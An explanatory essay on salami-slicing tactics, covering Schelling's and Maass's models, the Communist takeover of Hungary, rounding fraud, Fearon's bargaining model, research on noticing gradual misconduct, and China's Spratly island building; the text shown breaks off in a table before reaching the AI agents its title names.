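# Salami slicing in geopolitics and fraud, and what it shows about restraints on AI agents

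## What salami slicing is

Salami slicing means using many small steps to reach a large result that other people would have resisted or refused if someone had attempted it all at once. In international politics, the term describes states that gain territory or influence a little at a time. In fraud, it describes thefts of tiny sums, repeated many times. The best-known illustration comes from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Thomas Schelling's book on military threats, *Arms and Influence* (1966). A child whose parents have told him not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, since that does not yet count as being "in". If his parents let it pass, he stands up, and no more of him is under water than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that he also keeps coming back, so it evens out. Before long he is swimming, and his parents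 are shouting at him not to go too far.

Each of the child's moves is a slice. The parents have a response threshold, the size or kind of act below which they do nothing, and it clearly allows more than the rule they announced. The baseline, the state of affairs against which they judge the next move, shifts every time they give way. When the child stands up, he is no wetter than before, but "before" now means sitting with his feet in the water rather than being on the dry bank. He also keeps changing the measure, from the meaning of a word to the amount of leg under water to an average over time.

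Schelling was really writing about governments, and he thought that every commitment has this kind of threshold. No state starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border, and usually even the state itself is unsure how much it would tolerate. Another government can therefore test the limit by stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. If the other side objects, the government blames an accident or a disobedient officer. If nobody objects, it carries on, and the trespass becomes a precedent that raises the threshold.

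### The definition and its parts

In salami slicing, one party (the slicer) takes a series of steps that another party (the responder) could stop, punish or refuse. The steps serve or produce one result. Each step, with sizes s₁ to sₙ, is smaller than the responder's threshold T, but the total s₁ + … + sₙ is larger than T. If the threshold is 100 and each step is 30, a responder who keeps a running total acts at the fourth step, while one who measures each step from where the last one ended never acts.

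Adding up the steps works well for money but only loosely for politics, because a moved fence and a dismissed minister can't be measured in the same unit. Someone has to judge what the political steps amount to, and the slicer will usually dispute that judgment. The condition that the steps produce one result excludes a series of unrelated events. For example, a year of border incidents involving smugglers, lost hikers and a drunken patrol may not add up to anything.

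*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) offers a narrower definition for rival states, along with a formal model of when the tactic is worthwhile. Maass thought scholars had used the term for decades without a clear definition, and he gave it four features. The first is an enduring rivalry, in which the same parties compete over a long period and each sees a small loss as the possible start of larger ones. The second is the fait accompli. The third is limited scope, meaning that the slicer keeps each change small enough that it does not expect major retaliation. The fourth is the prospect of repetition. The repetition need not happen, because Maass treats salami tactics as a policy rather than an outcome, so a state that tries one slice and is firmly rebuffed has still used them.

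A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, and which the other must accept or try to reverse. Maass's examples include a wider patrol route, a new fortification and an occupied piece of land. The change shifts the risk of starting a confrontation from the slicer to the defender, who may have to begin a fight over something too small to be worth one.

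That shift undoes much of the advantage of deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. As Schelling puts it, a state that deters can dig in, lay mines and wait, because the other side has to move first. Once the other side has moved unpunished, waiting achieves nothing. The defender must now make it go back. Schelling called this "compellence", and it requires the defender to act, set a deadline and specify how far back the other side must go. Governments often try to strengthen deterrence by publicly announcing a threshold for responding, called a red line. The announced threshold can differ from the one they would act on, as it did for the parents on the bank.

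Salami-slicing fraud has only some of the features Maass identifies. Popik, in *Salami Slicing (Salami Technique; Salami Attack)*, an entry in a collection of word histories, gives the standard example, in which someone arranges for a system to round every transaction down to the nearest cent and moves the leftover fractions into another account. Each theft is limited in scope, and the thefts are repeated many times. But there is no rivalry, because the account holders are not competing with the thief and do not know there is one. Only half of the fait accompli is present, since the change happens without the account holders' consent but they never have to decide whether to accept it.

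### Hungary, 1945 to 1948

The name comes from Hungary after the Second World War, when the Soviet army occupied the country and Mátyás Rákosi led its Communist Party. In the free election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party, a moderate right-wing party, won 57 percent of the vote, according to the historian Peter Kenez in *Before the Uprising* (2022). The Communists won 17 percent, about the same as the Social Democrats, but within three years the Communists ran the country alone.

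Rákosi (1952), in *How we took over Hungary*, an address to party trainees, explained the method with some pride. The party "measured possible reactions carefully" and made modest claims first where it could, so that its opponents would have no reason to unite. It first asked for state control of the banks, and later for nationalisation of the biggest ones. In industry, it started with the mines and moved up to the large machine factories and foundries in four or five stages over several years. The land reform spared most of the better-off peasants. In 1945 the leaders discussed their final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat, only inside party meetings, because even a theoretical discussion would have alarmed their coalition partners.

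The Communists treated the Smallholders the same way. Soon after losing the election they demanded the posts of deputy prime minister and interior minister, and after some delay they received both. In March 1946 they formed a Left Bloc with the Social Democrats, the Peasant Party and the trade unions, and brought more than 40,000 demonstrators onto the streets of Budapest, by Rákosi's count. They wanted the Smallholders to throw out the "reactionaries" in their ranks, and the Smallholders expelled 21 deputies. This did not necessarily look outrageous from abroad. *The Struggle in Hungary* (1947), a comment in the British weekly *The Spectator*, sharply criticised the Communists' campaign but still called the first demand for a purge "no doubt justified".

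Over the next winter the Communists announced that they had uncovered a conspiracy. In February 1947 they accused Béla Kovács, one of the Smallholders' leaders, of belonging to it, a charge that Kenez calls baseless. Parliament refused to lift his immunity, so the Soviet authorities arrested him. The Smallholders also expelled thirty-two deputies under pressure as alleged counterrevolutionaries, by Kenez's count. By early June the prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, had resigned while on holiday in Switzerland, after the Communists accused him of taking part in the conspiracy. The Communists then forced out the Social Democratic leaders who wanted to keep some independence, and absorbed what remained of that party in the first half of 1948.

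Each cut made the next one easier. The Smallholder deputies expelled first were, roughly, the ones most likely to refuse the next demand. Those who stayed had already complied once and conceded that their party contained people who deserved expulsion. In Kenez's account, the party spent its time apologising, and its own left wing openly supported the Communists' demands. The Social Democrats had joined the bloc against the Smallholders in 1946, and when their own turn came, no strong party was left to support them. Time magazine remarked that Hungary's anti-Communist leaders had let themselves "be cut down one by one" when they could have refused office together. President Zoltán Tildy, himself a Smallholder, stayed in office after Nagy's fall, and then he was accused too. Unlike the parents in Schelling's example, who are as strong at the end of the afternoon as at the start, the Smallholders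 lost some of their capacity to respond with each cut.

Hungary gave salami tactics their name, but it is still an awkward example of them. The Communists had an occupying army behind them, and they did not acquire the security police by slices. Rákosi said, in an account Time reported in April 1952, that his party claimed the State Security Authority from the first minute and refused to share it with the coalition. So the Smallholders often gave way because they expected to lose a fight, not because the demand seemed too small to fight over. Most of the slices also began as demands that the Smallholders accepted under pressure. The arrest of Kovács, which went ahead after parliament had refused to allow it, comes much closer to a fait accompli in Maass's sense.

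It is doubtful that Rákosi coined the phrase. Reference works usually credit him, and in the English version of his 1952 address he says "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'". But *Salami and Reparations* quotes another translation, "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'", which sounds more like he was repeating a familiar expression. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary citation from *Time* of 9 June 1947, which reports the talk of Budapest as "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". People were therefore using the image about him almost five years before the address. The historian Norman Stone has suggested that it came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-Communist politician. Rákosi may also have used it in the 1940s, but the address shows only that he adopted it and helped to make it famous.

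### Plans, drift and what the responder sees

Kenez's more serious doubt about Rákosi's story is whether there was any plan. He thinks Rákosi gave himself too much credit. In his account, pressure on the opposition grew as the Cold War hardened and Moscow allowed, encouraged and finally ordered its allies to go further. People living through it saw a series of crises and could not tell which were the turning points. Mark Mazower (1998), in an extract headed *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, likewise writes that the takeovers across Eastern Europe "looked similar in retrospect", though their rhythms had differed.

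If they are right, the neat sequence of slices is partly a product of hindsight. Hungary still fits the definition, though. Kenez himself says that the Communists wanted to extend their power without limit, and that the open question was how much their Soviet masters would permit. A party that always wants more and takes what it can at each opportunity is slicing, even if it has no schedule. Maass likewise allows that the steps may follow a campaign planned in advance, or that early successes may create opportunities nobody foresaw.

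Honest drift differs from salami slicing in that nobody intends the cumulative change. A committee might grant one exception to a rule, then a second because the case resembles the first, and so on for years until the rule is gone, although no member wanted to abolish it and the committee would have voted against doing so. Drift and slicing can look identical from outside for a long time, and slicers have every reason to encourage the confusion, which is why Schelling's probing governments claim their moves were accidents. One rough test is to point out the cumulative change and see how people respond. People who have drifted may well be dismayed and want to go back, while a slicer will tend to argue that the last step was nothing new. The test can fail because a clever slicer can retreat for a while, and people who drifted can grow attached to exceptions that suit them. The difference matters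 in practice because threatening to punish the cumulative change does little to stop drift when nobody involved is considering that change.

Responders also differ in what they see. A slice is tolerated when the responder sees the change and lets it pass. The Smallholders knew about every expulsion because they had carried them out. Similarly, a government may see that a neighbour's fence is a little further forward than last year, consider the consequences of moving it back, and leave it there. A slice is unnoticed when the responder never learns of it, as when a rounding fraud takes a fraction of a cent from an account holder. The account holder might be willing to object and lacks only the information. Better detection does little for a government that has already seen the fence, because it needs a response with few enough drawbacks to be worth using on so small a change. In mixed cases,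 people see every step but miss the overall change. Kenez's Hungarians, who saw crises and not a direction, seem to have been in roughly that position.

The two kinds of slice also expose the slicer to different risks. A slicer facing a watchful responder has to guess where the threshold lies, and the guess can be badly wrong. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold, and that the Soviet Union kept building up its forces in Cuba without realising there was a limit. A thief who shaves fractions of a cent has less to guess about, because he only needs to keep each theft too small for anyone to look into.

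## Why each small step goes unanswered

A responder who sees a small step and lets it pass has often judged, correctly, that stopping it would be worse for them than tolerating it. *Salami Tactics* formally models this judgment for two rival states. The same reasoning applies to anyone who has to spend money or time, or take a risk, to object.

### The responder's sums

The model has two moves. The slicer decides whether to take a slice. If it does, the responder either accepts the new situation or retaliates, and retaliation can mean anything from economic sanctions to war. These are the quantities involved:

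| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | what the responder loses, and the slicer gains, from this slice |
| x | the further losses the responder expects if it accepts |
| r | the cost to the responder of retaliating |
| v | the probability that retaliation reverses the slice |
| c | the cost to the slicer of taking the slice |
| g | the further gains the slicer expects |
| u | the punishment that retaliation inflicts on the slicer |
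| p | the probability that the responder accepts |

(Maass writes x for both sides' expectations and tells them apart with subscripts. The letter g replaces the slicer's version here.)

A responder who accepts the slice expects to lose i + x. A responder who retaliates pays r whatever happens, and with probability 1 − v the retaliation fails and it loses i + x as well. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

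i + x < r + (1 − v)(i + x)

which simplifies to

r > v(i + x).

The right-hand side is the loss that retaliation would prevent on average. Dividing both sides by v shows that the responder acts only when i + x, the loss from the slice plus the losses it expects to follow, is greater than r/v. If r is 10 and retaliation works half the time, this threshold is 20. Cutting thinly keeps i small, but that doesn't help the slicer much if the responder expects large losses later.

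The slicer has a condition of its own. A slice is worth taking when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + g) > c + (1 − p)u.

The left side is the present and future gain, reduced by the chance that retaliation comes and succeeds. The right side is the cost of the move and the expected punishment. If the slicer is sure that the responder will accept, p is 1 and the condition simplifies to i + g > c.

Together, the two sides' conditions give the range of slices that a slicer can expect to get away with:

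c − g < i < r/v − x.

A slice below this range isn't worth taking, and one above it provokes a response. Maass's five conditions favouring salami tactics are the five ways to widen the range. The upper limit rises when retaliation is burdensome (high r), when it is unlikely to undo the slice (low v) and when the responder fears little further loss (low x). The lower limit falls when the slice is easy to take (low c) and when the slicer expects it to lead to more (high g).

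Slicers can influence most of these. They raise r by threatening to hit back or warning loudly of escalation. They lower v by occupying or building something before the responder decides what to do, so that retaliation could punish the change but hardly undo it. They keep c down by picking places where the rival has only minor interests, or by letting sympathetic private groups carry out most of the step. They lower x by giving a reason that sounds legitimate and limited, as Hitler did when he justified annexing Austria by national self-determination. In Maass's account, such reasons help people in the rival government who already want to let the matter go argue their case.

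The slicer wants both a low x and a high g, but the two are somewhat in tension. It does best when it expects large further gains and its victim expects small further losses, although both are guesses about the same future. Rákosi's party managed this in 1945 by keeping its final aim secret. This gets harder with each slice, because frequent or brazen steps suggest that the slicer won't stop.

All these quantities in the model are the slicer's estimates, even r and x, which belong to the responder. The model therefore predicts when a slicer will try, and a slicer who misjudges how much the responder cares will try and fail. A slicer may also go ahead while fully expecting punishment. When p is 0, the condition for acting becomes (1 − v)(i + g) > c + u, which can hold if the prize is valuable and hard to take back. Maass explains Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, which brought sanctions, this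 way.

### Ten slices of three

In an invented example, a slicer wants something worth 30 to the responder and can take it in ten slices of 3. Retaliating causes the responder a loss of 10 and works half the time, so r = 10, v = 0.5 and the threshold for retaliating is 20. If the slicer grabs all 30 at once, retaliating prevents an average loss of 15 and causes one of 10, so the responder resists. If the slicer takes 3 and the responder judges that slice alone, retaliating prevents an average loss of only 1.5 and still causes one of 10, so the responder accepts.

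With a series, the response to the first slice depends on x, the further loss the responder expects. A responder that expects all ten slices puts x at 27, sees 30 at stake and resists, just as it would have resisted the single seizure. If it puts x below 17, it sees less than 20 at stake and gives in. Giving in need not be naive, since a responder that expects another five slices still does better to accept the first.

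Suppose the responder gives in four times and then becomes certain that the slicer means to take everything. It has lost 12 and has 18 left. Retaliating would save 9 on average and cost 10, so even knowing the slicer's aim, the responder does better to give in to the other six slices too. It ends up losing all 30, although it would have fought at the start had it known that aim, and it may have acted sensibly at every stage given what it believed.

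This result relies on the assumption that retaliation protects only the current slice and any later ones. If one successful response could also recover the earlier slices, 30 would remain at stake however long the responder waited, so it could hold off until it had proof. The assumption seems about right for Hungary's Smallholders, who could hardly have reassembled the party they had purged. It is much less accurate for money that a bank can trace and refund.

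On these numbers alone, the slicer could take everything in two slices of 15 instead of ten smaller ones, because a responder who expected no further losses would accept any single loss below 20. But a responder who had just lost half of what they had would find it hard to keep expecting no further losses. A large slice is also far more likely to start a fight if the slicer has misjudged the threshold.

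### The far-sighted responder

One could object that a far-sighted responder would always stop the first slice, because it would see that the tenth follows from the first and act while there was still 30 to save. Salami tactics would then work only on short-sighted responders.

One answer is that nobody gives the responder a list of ten slices. At the time of the first one, all it can see is a single new border post, say, and plenty of border posts lead to nothing. Suppose the responder thinks that there is a probability q that a full series has begun, and that otherwise this slice is the only one. Then x is 27q, and resisting the first slice is better than giving in for good only if q is above about 63 percent. The required confidence then rises with every slice the responder lets go:

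| Slices already lost | Left to save if the series is real | Confidence needed to resist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 63% |
| 1 | 27 | 71% |
| 2 | 24 | 81% |
| 3 | 21 | 94% |
| 4 | 18 | resisting no longer pays |

Each new slice is also evidence of a series, so the responder should grow more confident that one is under way. Whether that confidence grows fast enough depends partly on the slicer, who can slow it by pausing for a year, apologising, or blaming a local commander.

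The case for waiting is stronger than the table suggests. Maass's model gives the responder only one decision, whereas a real responder can accept the first slice and still resist the second. Suppose a second slice would prove that there is a series. If there is one, the responder loses an extra 1.5 on average by waiting for that proof. If there isn't, it loses an extra 8.5 by retaliating at once, since it gives up 10 to avoid an average loss of 1.5. Retaliating at once is then the better choice only if the responder is more than 85 percent sure that there is a series, so a careful responder will usually let the first slice go. But the second slice often proves nothing either, and the responder then has the same reason to wait for the third.

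It may also be hard to tell which slice to resist. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of landlords, who rarely throw tenants out by force because they can turn off the water and electricity and wait. The first evening by candlelight is a nuisance, and the second is not much worse. Schelling thought blockades work the same way. An invasion of Berlin would have been sudden and would have required a response, but cutting off the city's supplies would have done little harm on the first day and not much more on the second.

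Uncertainty isn't strictly necessary, however. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that know each other's strengths and costs and look ahead without limit, and something very like salami tactics still appears.

In his model, two states divide a territory between them over many periods. In each period the first state takes what it wants, and the second either accepts the new division or goes to war. War is costly and eliminates one of the two. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held before the latest grab, so a state that accepts a loss today will fight at worse odds tomorrow. Both states care somewhat less about the future than about the present. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value the future, and it is close to 1 for a patient state.

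The game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, which means a single pair of strategies that neither side would want to abandon at any stage. In that equilibrium there is no war. The first state takes just enough each time to leave the second indifferent between fighting and accepting. In Fearon's simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the second state neither likes nor dislikes risk. Writing k for the second state's cost of war, each slice is then

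k(1 − δ)²

of the territory, and the slicing goes on until the second state has nothing left.

The formula follows because the second state can always fight next period instead. Postponing the war by one period is worth k(1 − δ) to it, because a later loss counts for less than an immediate one. Giving up a share s of the territory permanently means a loss of s/(1 − δ), the discounted total of doing without that share in every period from now on. The first state chooses s so that the two amounts are equal, which gives s = k(1 − δ)². In effect, the second state keeps giving up a small piece of land for one more period of peace, and it never has a reason to refuse. The responder in the ten-slice illustration, by contrast, gained nothing from postponing a fight it knew was coming, so once it was sure of the whole series it resisted at the first slice.

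Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 per period and a war would reduce the second state's payoff by 2. Each slice is then 2 percent of the territory if δ is 0.9, and 0.5 percent if δ is 0.95.

Foresight helps the responder here, but less than the objection implies. Fearon compares this result with a case in which territory has no effect on military strength. In that case, the first state takes k(1 − δ) once, or 20 percent of the territory when δ is 0.9, and then stops. When territory does add to military strength, the second state knows that every concession weakens it, so it agrees only to much smaller ones and loses just 2 percent at a time. But after ten periods it has lost the same 20 percent, and the first state continues to take more.

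The peaceful outcome depends on three conditions. First, neither state likes gambling for its own sake, which is probably true of most governments. Second, the stakes can be divided into pieces as small as the slicer likes. If the smallest possible piece is still a noticeable loss, a patient responder will refuse to give it up, and there will be a war if the slicer would rather fight than live with the present division. Third, the odds in a war change smoothly as land changes hands. They may not if the next small piece lies across a river or commands the surrounding country. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example. Both sides might gain if the slicer could credibly promise to take that piece and stop, but once it held the piece, it would have every reason to use its new advantage.

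Even when these conditions hold, how far the slicing goes depends on how much a little extra land helps in a war. If it helps a lot, the state that starts ahead gradually takes all or nearly all of the other's land. If it helps only a little, the concessions tend to stop at a roughly equal division, because the side losing ground keeps most of its fighting strength and values each remaining piece of land more.

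Fearon's model is highly simplified. In it, the only way to resist is a war to the finish, but most responders to small steps have milder options, and a responder with an easy and reliable way to push back would tolerate less. The model still works well as a reply to the objection because nobody in it is short-sighted or confused.

### Whether gradual change is harder to notice

Both models assume that the responder sees each step for what it is. A popular psychological explanation for the success of slicing is that people fail to notice bad behaviour when it worsens slowly. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this idea in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, using photographs of a jar of pennies.

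In their first experiment, 76 people looked at a series of these photographs, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth. Approving paid 4 percent of the estimate and rejecting paid nothing, so participants had a reason to favor high estimates. But the computer checked the estimate 10 percent of the time, and participants lost $5 if it caught them approving one that was more than 10 percent off. The researchers wanted these incentives to resemble those of an auditor, who earns fees from the client but risks a penalty for being too lenient.

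The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by around 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. From the eleventh round to the sixteenth, both groups saw the same estimates, which were about 40 percent too high. The gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group 24 percent. The relative difference was largest in the eleventh round, when 26 percent of the gradual group approved and 3 percent of the abrupt group did. By the last round the figures were 61 and 37 percent, so quite a few people in the abrupt group had also started approving the inflated estimates. They had little financial reason to, since approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an average penalty of 50 cents.

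The second experiment, with 74 people, found approval rates of 43 and 12 percent over two rounds of inflated estimates. The participants then estimated the contents themselves, and were paid only if they came within 10 percent of the true amount. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The gradual group's sense of how much the jar held seems to have drifted upwards, but nowhere near as far as $14. If so, its members approved some estimates that they didn't really believe, which is closer to tolerating a slice than to failing to notice it.

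These findings are now in serious doubt. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record the source of the data in their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments in the paper. In his entry, Bazerman says he never had access to the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Because one of its two authors has disowned it, the paper is weak evidence, and the numbers above are better read as what it reported than as facts about people. But one failed replication doesn't show that people are good at noticing gradual change.

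*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the opportunity directly than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. This is evidence against the related belief that people slide into serious wrongdoing through minor wrongdoing. The experiments concern people's own misconduct, not what they notice in others, so they don't tell us how well a watchdog would do, but they are a reason to be wary of assuming that small steps make everything easier.

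Psychology can also work against the slicer. Maass notes that leaders in a long rivalry tend to see hostile intent in whatever the other side does, which raises x. They can also be slow to adjust after a loss and keep treating the old situation as normal for a time. The baseline may therefore shift slowly, which gives the slicer a reason to wait before cutting again. It is unclear whether these tendencies outweigh any failure to notice gradual change, and the answer probably varies by case.

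### Cheaper responses and unpredictable ones

Maass also goes through what the responder can do about each term in the model. The responder can lower r by preparing responses short of war, such as sanctions or a small seizure of its own somewhere else. It can raise v by watching likely targets closely and fortifying them, so that the slicer has no time to make a change permanent. Doing this openly also raises c. The responder can keep x from falling too low by reminding its own public where repeated small losses might lead. It can also make clear alliance commitments to reduce the further gains the slicer hopes for. But slicers prefer targets their rivals don't care much about, and those are the targets the rivals are least willing to put resources into protecting.

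Schelling suggested instead that a country whose commitments are vague at the edges, and which therefore can't get a reputation for honouring them in every detail, might get one for being "occasionally unreasonable". He compared this to setting a booby trap at random when one can't afford reliable trip-wires. A slicer who discovers a fixed threshold can keep cutting just beneath it, but if the responder sometimes reacts to trifles, the slicer can't be sure that even a small slice is safe.

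In the ten-slice illustration, suppose the responder reacts to each slice with a probability of one in ten. The chance that it never reacts in ten slices is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a slicer who takes all ten will probably face at least one response. Whether this deters the slicer depends on the punishment, which has to be far out of proportion to the slice when responses are this rare. Suppose a slice is worth 3 to the slicer, requires no effort or resources, and leads to nothing further. By the slicer's condition above, it is worth taking unless the punishment u is more than 28.5, which is over nine times the value of the slice. If the slice opens the way to more, the punishment has to be greater still.

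Threats to retaliate are also hard to make believable. A responder who retaliates against a single slice loses 10 to save 1.5, and the slicer knows this, so the responder has to seem like someone who might do it anyway. *The Art of Commitment* takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a maker of explosives walks past the London police with a bomb in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. The police leave him alone because they believe he would set it off. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made a similar threat in 1959, when he told the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus.

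Schelling didn't want the American government to make its threats convincing by becoming fanatical or impetuous. He called that "a high price to pay" and wrote that a government that has to appear responsible can't appear impetuous forever. He thought the United States was mature and rich enough to arrange a persuasive sequence of threatened responses, so that its enemies would not have to guess at a president's temper.

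Reacting at random has other drawbacks. The responder will sometimes punish a patrol that really was lost. Its allies risk being dragged into a crisis over almost nothing, and some may prefer a partner who lets small things go. The slicer may also decide that it can't back down either, and the two sides could then fight a war over a slice worth 3.

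## China's building on reefs in the Spratly Islands

The Spratlys are small islands and reefs in the southern part of the South China Sea. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei each claim some or all of them. China held none until 1988. Thirty years later it had seven artificial islands there, with long runways and anti-ship missiles, and no other government had made it give one up. Analysts often call this salami slicing, although some of the steps were very large.

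### Shelters for fishermen

Mischief Reef lies about 130 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Palawan and was under water at high tide before anyone built on it. Early in 1995 the Philippine navy found eight Chinese ships there and two structures under construction, according to The Philippine Star's *#Journeyto30 Reefs of mischief* (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *Manila Sends Force To Confront China*, written at the time, mentions five warships guarding them.

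Beijing's explanation changed as the evidence came out. IMOA's *Mischievous China makes more mischief* quotes Lauro Baja, then a senior official in the Philippine foreign ministry, as saying that Beijing first denied knowing about the structures. When photographs appeared in the newspapers, Beijing said that local fishing authorities had approved them as shelters for fishermen. The Chinese embassy in Manila blamed "low-level functionaries" who had acted without their government's knowledge.

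That was very probably untrue. Andrew Chubb's *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* cites the recollections of Liu Guojun, the fisheries official who organised the operation. Liu received a top-secret order in August 1994 to set up a base on the reef, and two vice-ministers of agriculture told him that "the higher levels" had decided on it. A research ship from another agency helped with the construction, which also suggests coordination from above. But the story was useful to China because it helped to keep x low in Maass's model, since junior officials who only wanted somewhere for fishermen to shelter would have had little reason to take more territory.

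The Philippines protested and sent more troops to the Spratlys, but the structures stayed. In May 1995, Chinese vessels blocked a Philippine ship that was taking journalists to see the reef. The United States and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, then expressed unprecedented public concern, and China went back to smaller, quieter steps but kept the reef. According to the Inquirer, the newspaper that first ran the column quoting Baja, at a meeting in Manila the head of a Chinese delegation refused to dismantle the structures and denied that China had ever offered to share them.

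In November 1998 a Philippine reconnaissance flight found that China was replacing the small wooden structures with two concrete ones that looked like forts. China still called them fishermen's shelters. Time's *Reef Wars* reports that the Philippine National Security Council met on 21 January to discuss the new structures, and that President Joseph Estrada dozed through most of the meeting. His defence secretary, Orlando Mercado, spoke of a "creeping invasion".

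At least some officials in Manila could see where the series was heading, but they had no good way to reverse it. The Monitor described the Philippines as the weakest of the six claimants. RSIS's *The South China Sea Dispute in Philippine Foreign Policy* explains that talks with China had failed to get the structures removed, and that the hope of a common threat uniting ASEAN had proved unrealistic. The Philippines turned to the United States instead, and in 1999 ratified an agreement on visits by American forces. The agreement might discourage a later slice, but it did not remove the forts China had already built.

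### From huts to runways

China had seized its six other Spratly reefs in 1988, when its navy fought Vietnamese forces, so the first slice there was not subtle. In Chubb's account, China put up huts on stilts, then replaced them in the early 1990s with much larger concrete "reef forts". Late in 2013 it began dredging to turn the outposts into islands. VERA Files' *China's latest expansion to deny PH access to Ayungin Shoal* reports that construction was already well advanced on five reefs while China was adding land at the other two, Mischief Reef and Subi Reef.

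Between 2013 and 2016 China created more than 3,200 acres (about 13 square kilometres) of land in disputed areas, mainly in the Spratlys, according to DredgeWire's *China is dumping tons of sand in the South China Sea*. Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam protests China's development of disputed reef in South China Sea* (2026) reports that Mischief Reef alone now has about 1,504 acres, citing the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a Washington research project that tracks the construction by satellite. Concrete covered most of a runway there by January 2016, and the finished runway is 2,700 metres long. Radio Free Asia's *Scarborough Shoal was a refuge for Filipino fishermen* also lists a large naval base, radar and missile systems on the reef.

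Beijing's general justification was that it has sovereignty over every feature inside its "nine-dash line", a boundary on Chinese maps that takes in most of the South China Sea. On that view, it needed nobody's consent to build. When it sent anti-ship cruise missiles to the Spratlys in 2018, it cited an increase in the US Navy's "freedom of navigation" operations, in which warships sail through waters to contest claims that Washington considers excessive. Chubb is sceptical of this explanation because China's moves at sea often result from decisions it made years earlier.

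The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013, and the United States began criticising the island building publicly in 2015, but the dredging continued. This step was too large to look much like a slice of salami, because governments couldn't pretend not to notice 13 square kilometres of new land in about three years, as they could with a hut on stilts. In Maass's terms, i was no longer small, and China got away with it mainly because retaliation was dangerous (high r) and unlikely to remove anything (low v). The small early steps helped create those conditions. Nobody had removed the huts or the forts, so the dredgers were enlarging places China already occupied, and China did not have to push anyone out.

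### Why a finished island is hard to answer

When a government threatens to build an island, its rivals can bargain with it or warn it off before construction begins, and it can still change its mind without giving anything up. Rivals lose that chance if it starts building without making a threat first. Chubb similarly distinguishes coercion, which makes rivals choose between changing their behaviour and risking punishment, from construction, which lets a state strengthen its position without engaging them at all.

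China's rivals could in principle have obstructed the dredgers, but dredging goes on for months, rather like the blockade of Berlin that Schelling discusses, and no single bargeload of sand is worth a collision at sea. The purpose of new land is also unclear at first. The long runways in the Spratlys can take large civilian aircraft as well as bombers, so a rival who waits for proof of a military purpose may not get it until missiles have been deployed there.

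By then the choices are worse. Sanctions would punish China but leave the island in place. Bombing could wreck the runway, but it would mean attacking Chinese forces, and China could repair the damage afterwards. The remaining option is to make Beijing abandon an expensive base in full view of its own public, which is compellence in Schelling's sense. Meanwhile, the island makes further steps easier because ships can use it to stay in the area longer. Chubb thinks the problem extends beyond the islands, because so much Chinese activity is already under way that "deterring" the next act may mean compelling China to stop what it has been doing for years.

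### The 2016 ruling

On 12 July 2016, a tribunal under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea decided the Philippines' case unanimously. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) explains that the case concerned rights at sea, the legal status of certain features and the lawfulness of some Chinese actions. The tribunal did not settle who owned the islands.

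Under the convention, an island that can sustain human habitation or economic life gives its owner an exclusive economic zone, with rights to fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles out. A rock that can't gives only a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, and a reef submerged at high tide gives neither. The tribunal judged each feature by its natural condition, so China could not improve a reef's legal status by piling sand on it. Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration* notes that the tribunal relied heavily on archives and old hydrographic surveys. The tribunal concluded that Mischief, Subi and Hughes Reefs had all been under water at high tide, and that none of the features China claimed could generate an exclusive economic zone.

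Mischief Reef lies within 200 nautical miles of Palawan, in waters that no possible Chinese entitlement overlaps. *South China Sea Arbitration Award*, a law journal article, reports the tribunal's conclusion that the reef is part of the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and continental shelf. In *The significance of The South China Sea Arbitration*, the barrister Christopher Ward summarises the tribunal's finding that China unlawfully interfered with Philippine rights by building in that zone.

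The tribunal kept its baseline fixed by comparing the new islands with the reefs as they were before anyone built on them, rather than with the forts of the 1990s. It needed good records to do this, because China had buried much of the physical evidence. The award, *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), found that the building work had permanently destroyed evidence of the natural condition of seven reefs and had done severe, irreparable harm to their coral. It also cites an expert report that calls the harm from burying reef habitat "near-permanent".

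The ruling gave other governments a strong legal argument for ignoring any territorial sea that China claims around Mischief Reef, but it did not get the island removed. China had rejected the arbitration before the tribunal ruled, and two years after the ruling it sent the cruise missiles.

### Chubb's count of assertive acts

Chubb set out to measure when China's behaviour had changed. He defined assertiveness as statements and behaviour that strengthen a state's position in a dispute, and he identified 132 cases between 1970 and 2015. A case is an increase on the previous year, in which China used a new method, used an old one more often or applied it over a wider area. He gave each case the highest of four labels that fitted it:

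| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Claiming the area without threatening anyone | Laws, diplomatic notes |
| Demonstrative | Administering the area without confronting rivals | Patrols, surveys, construction |
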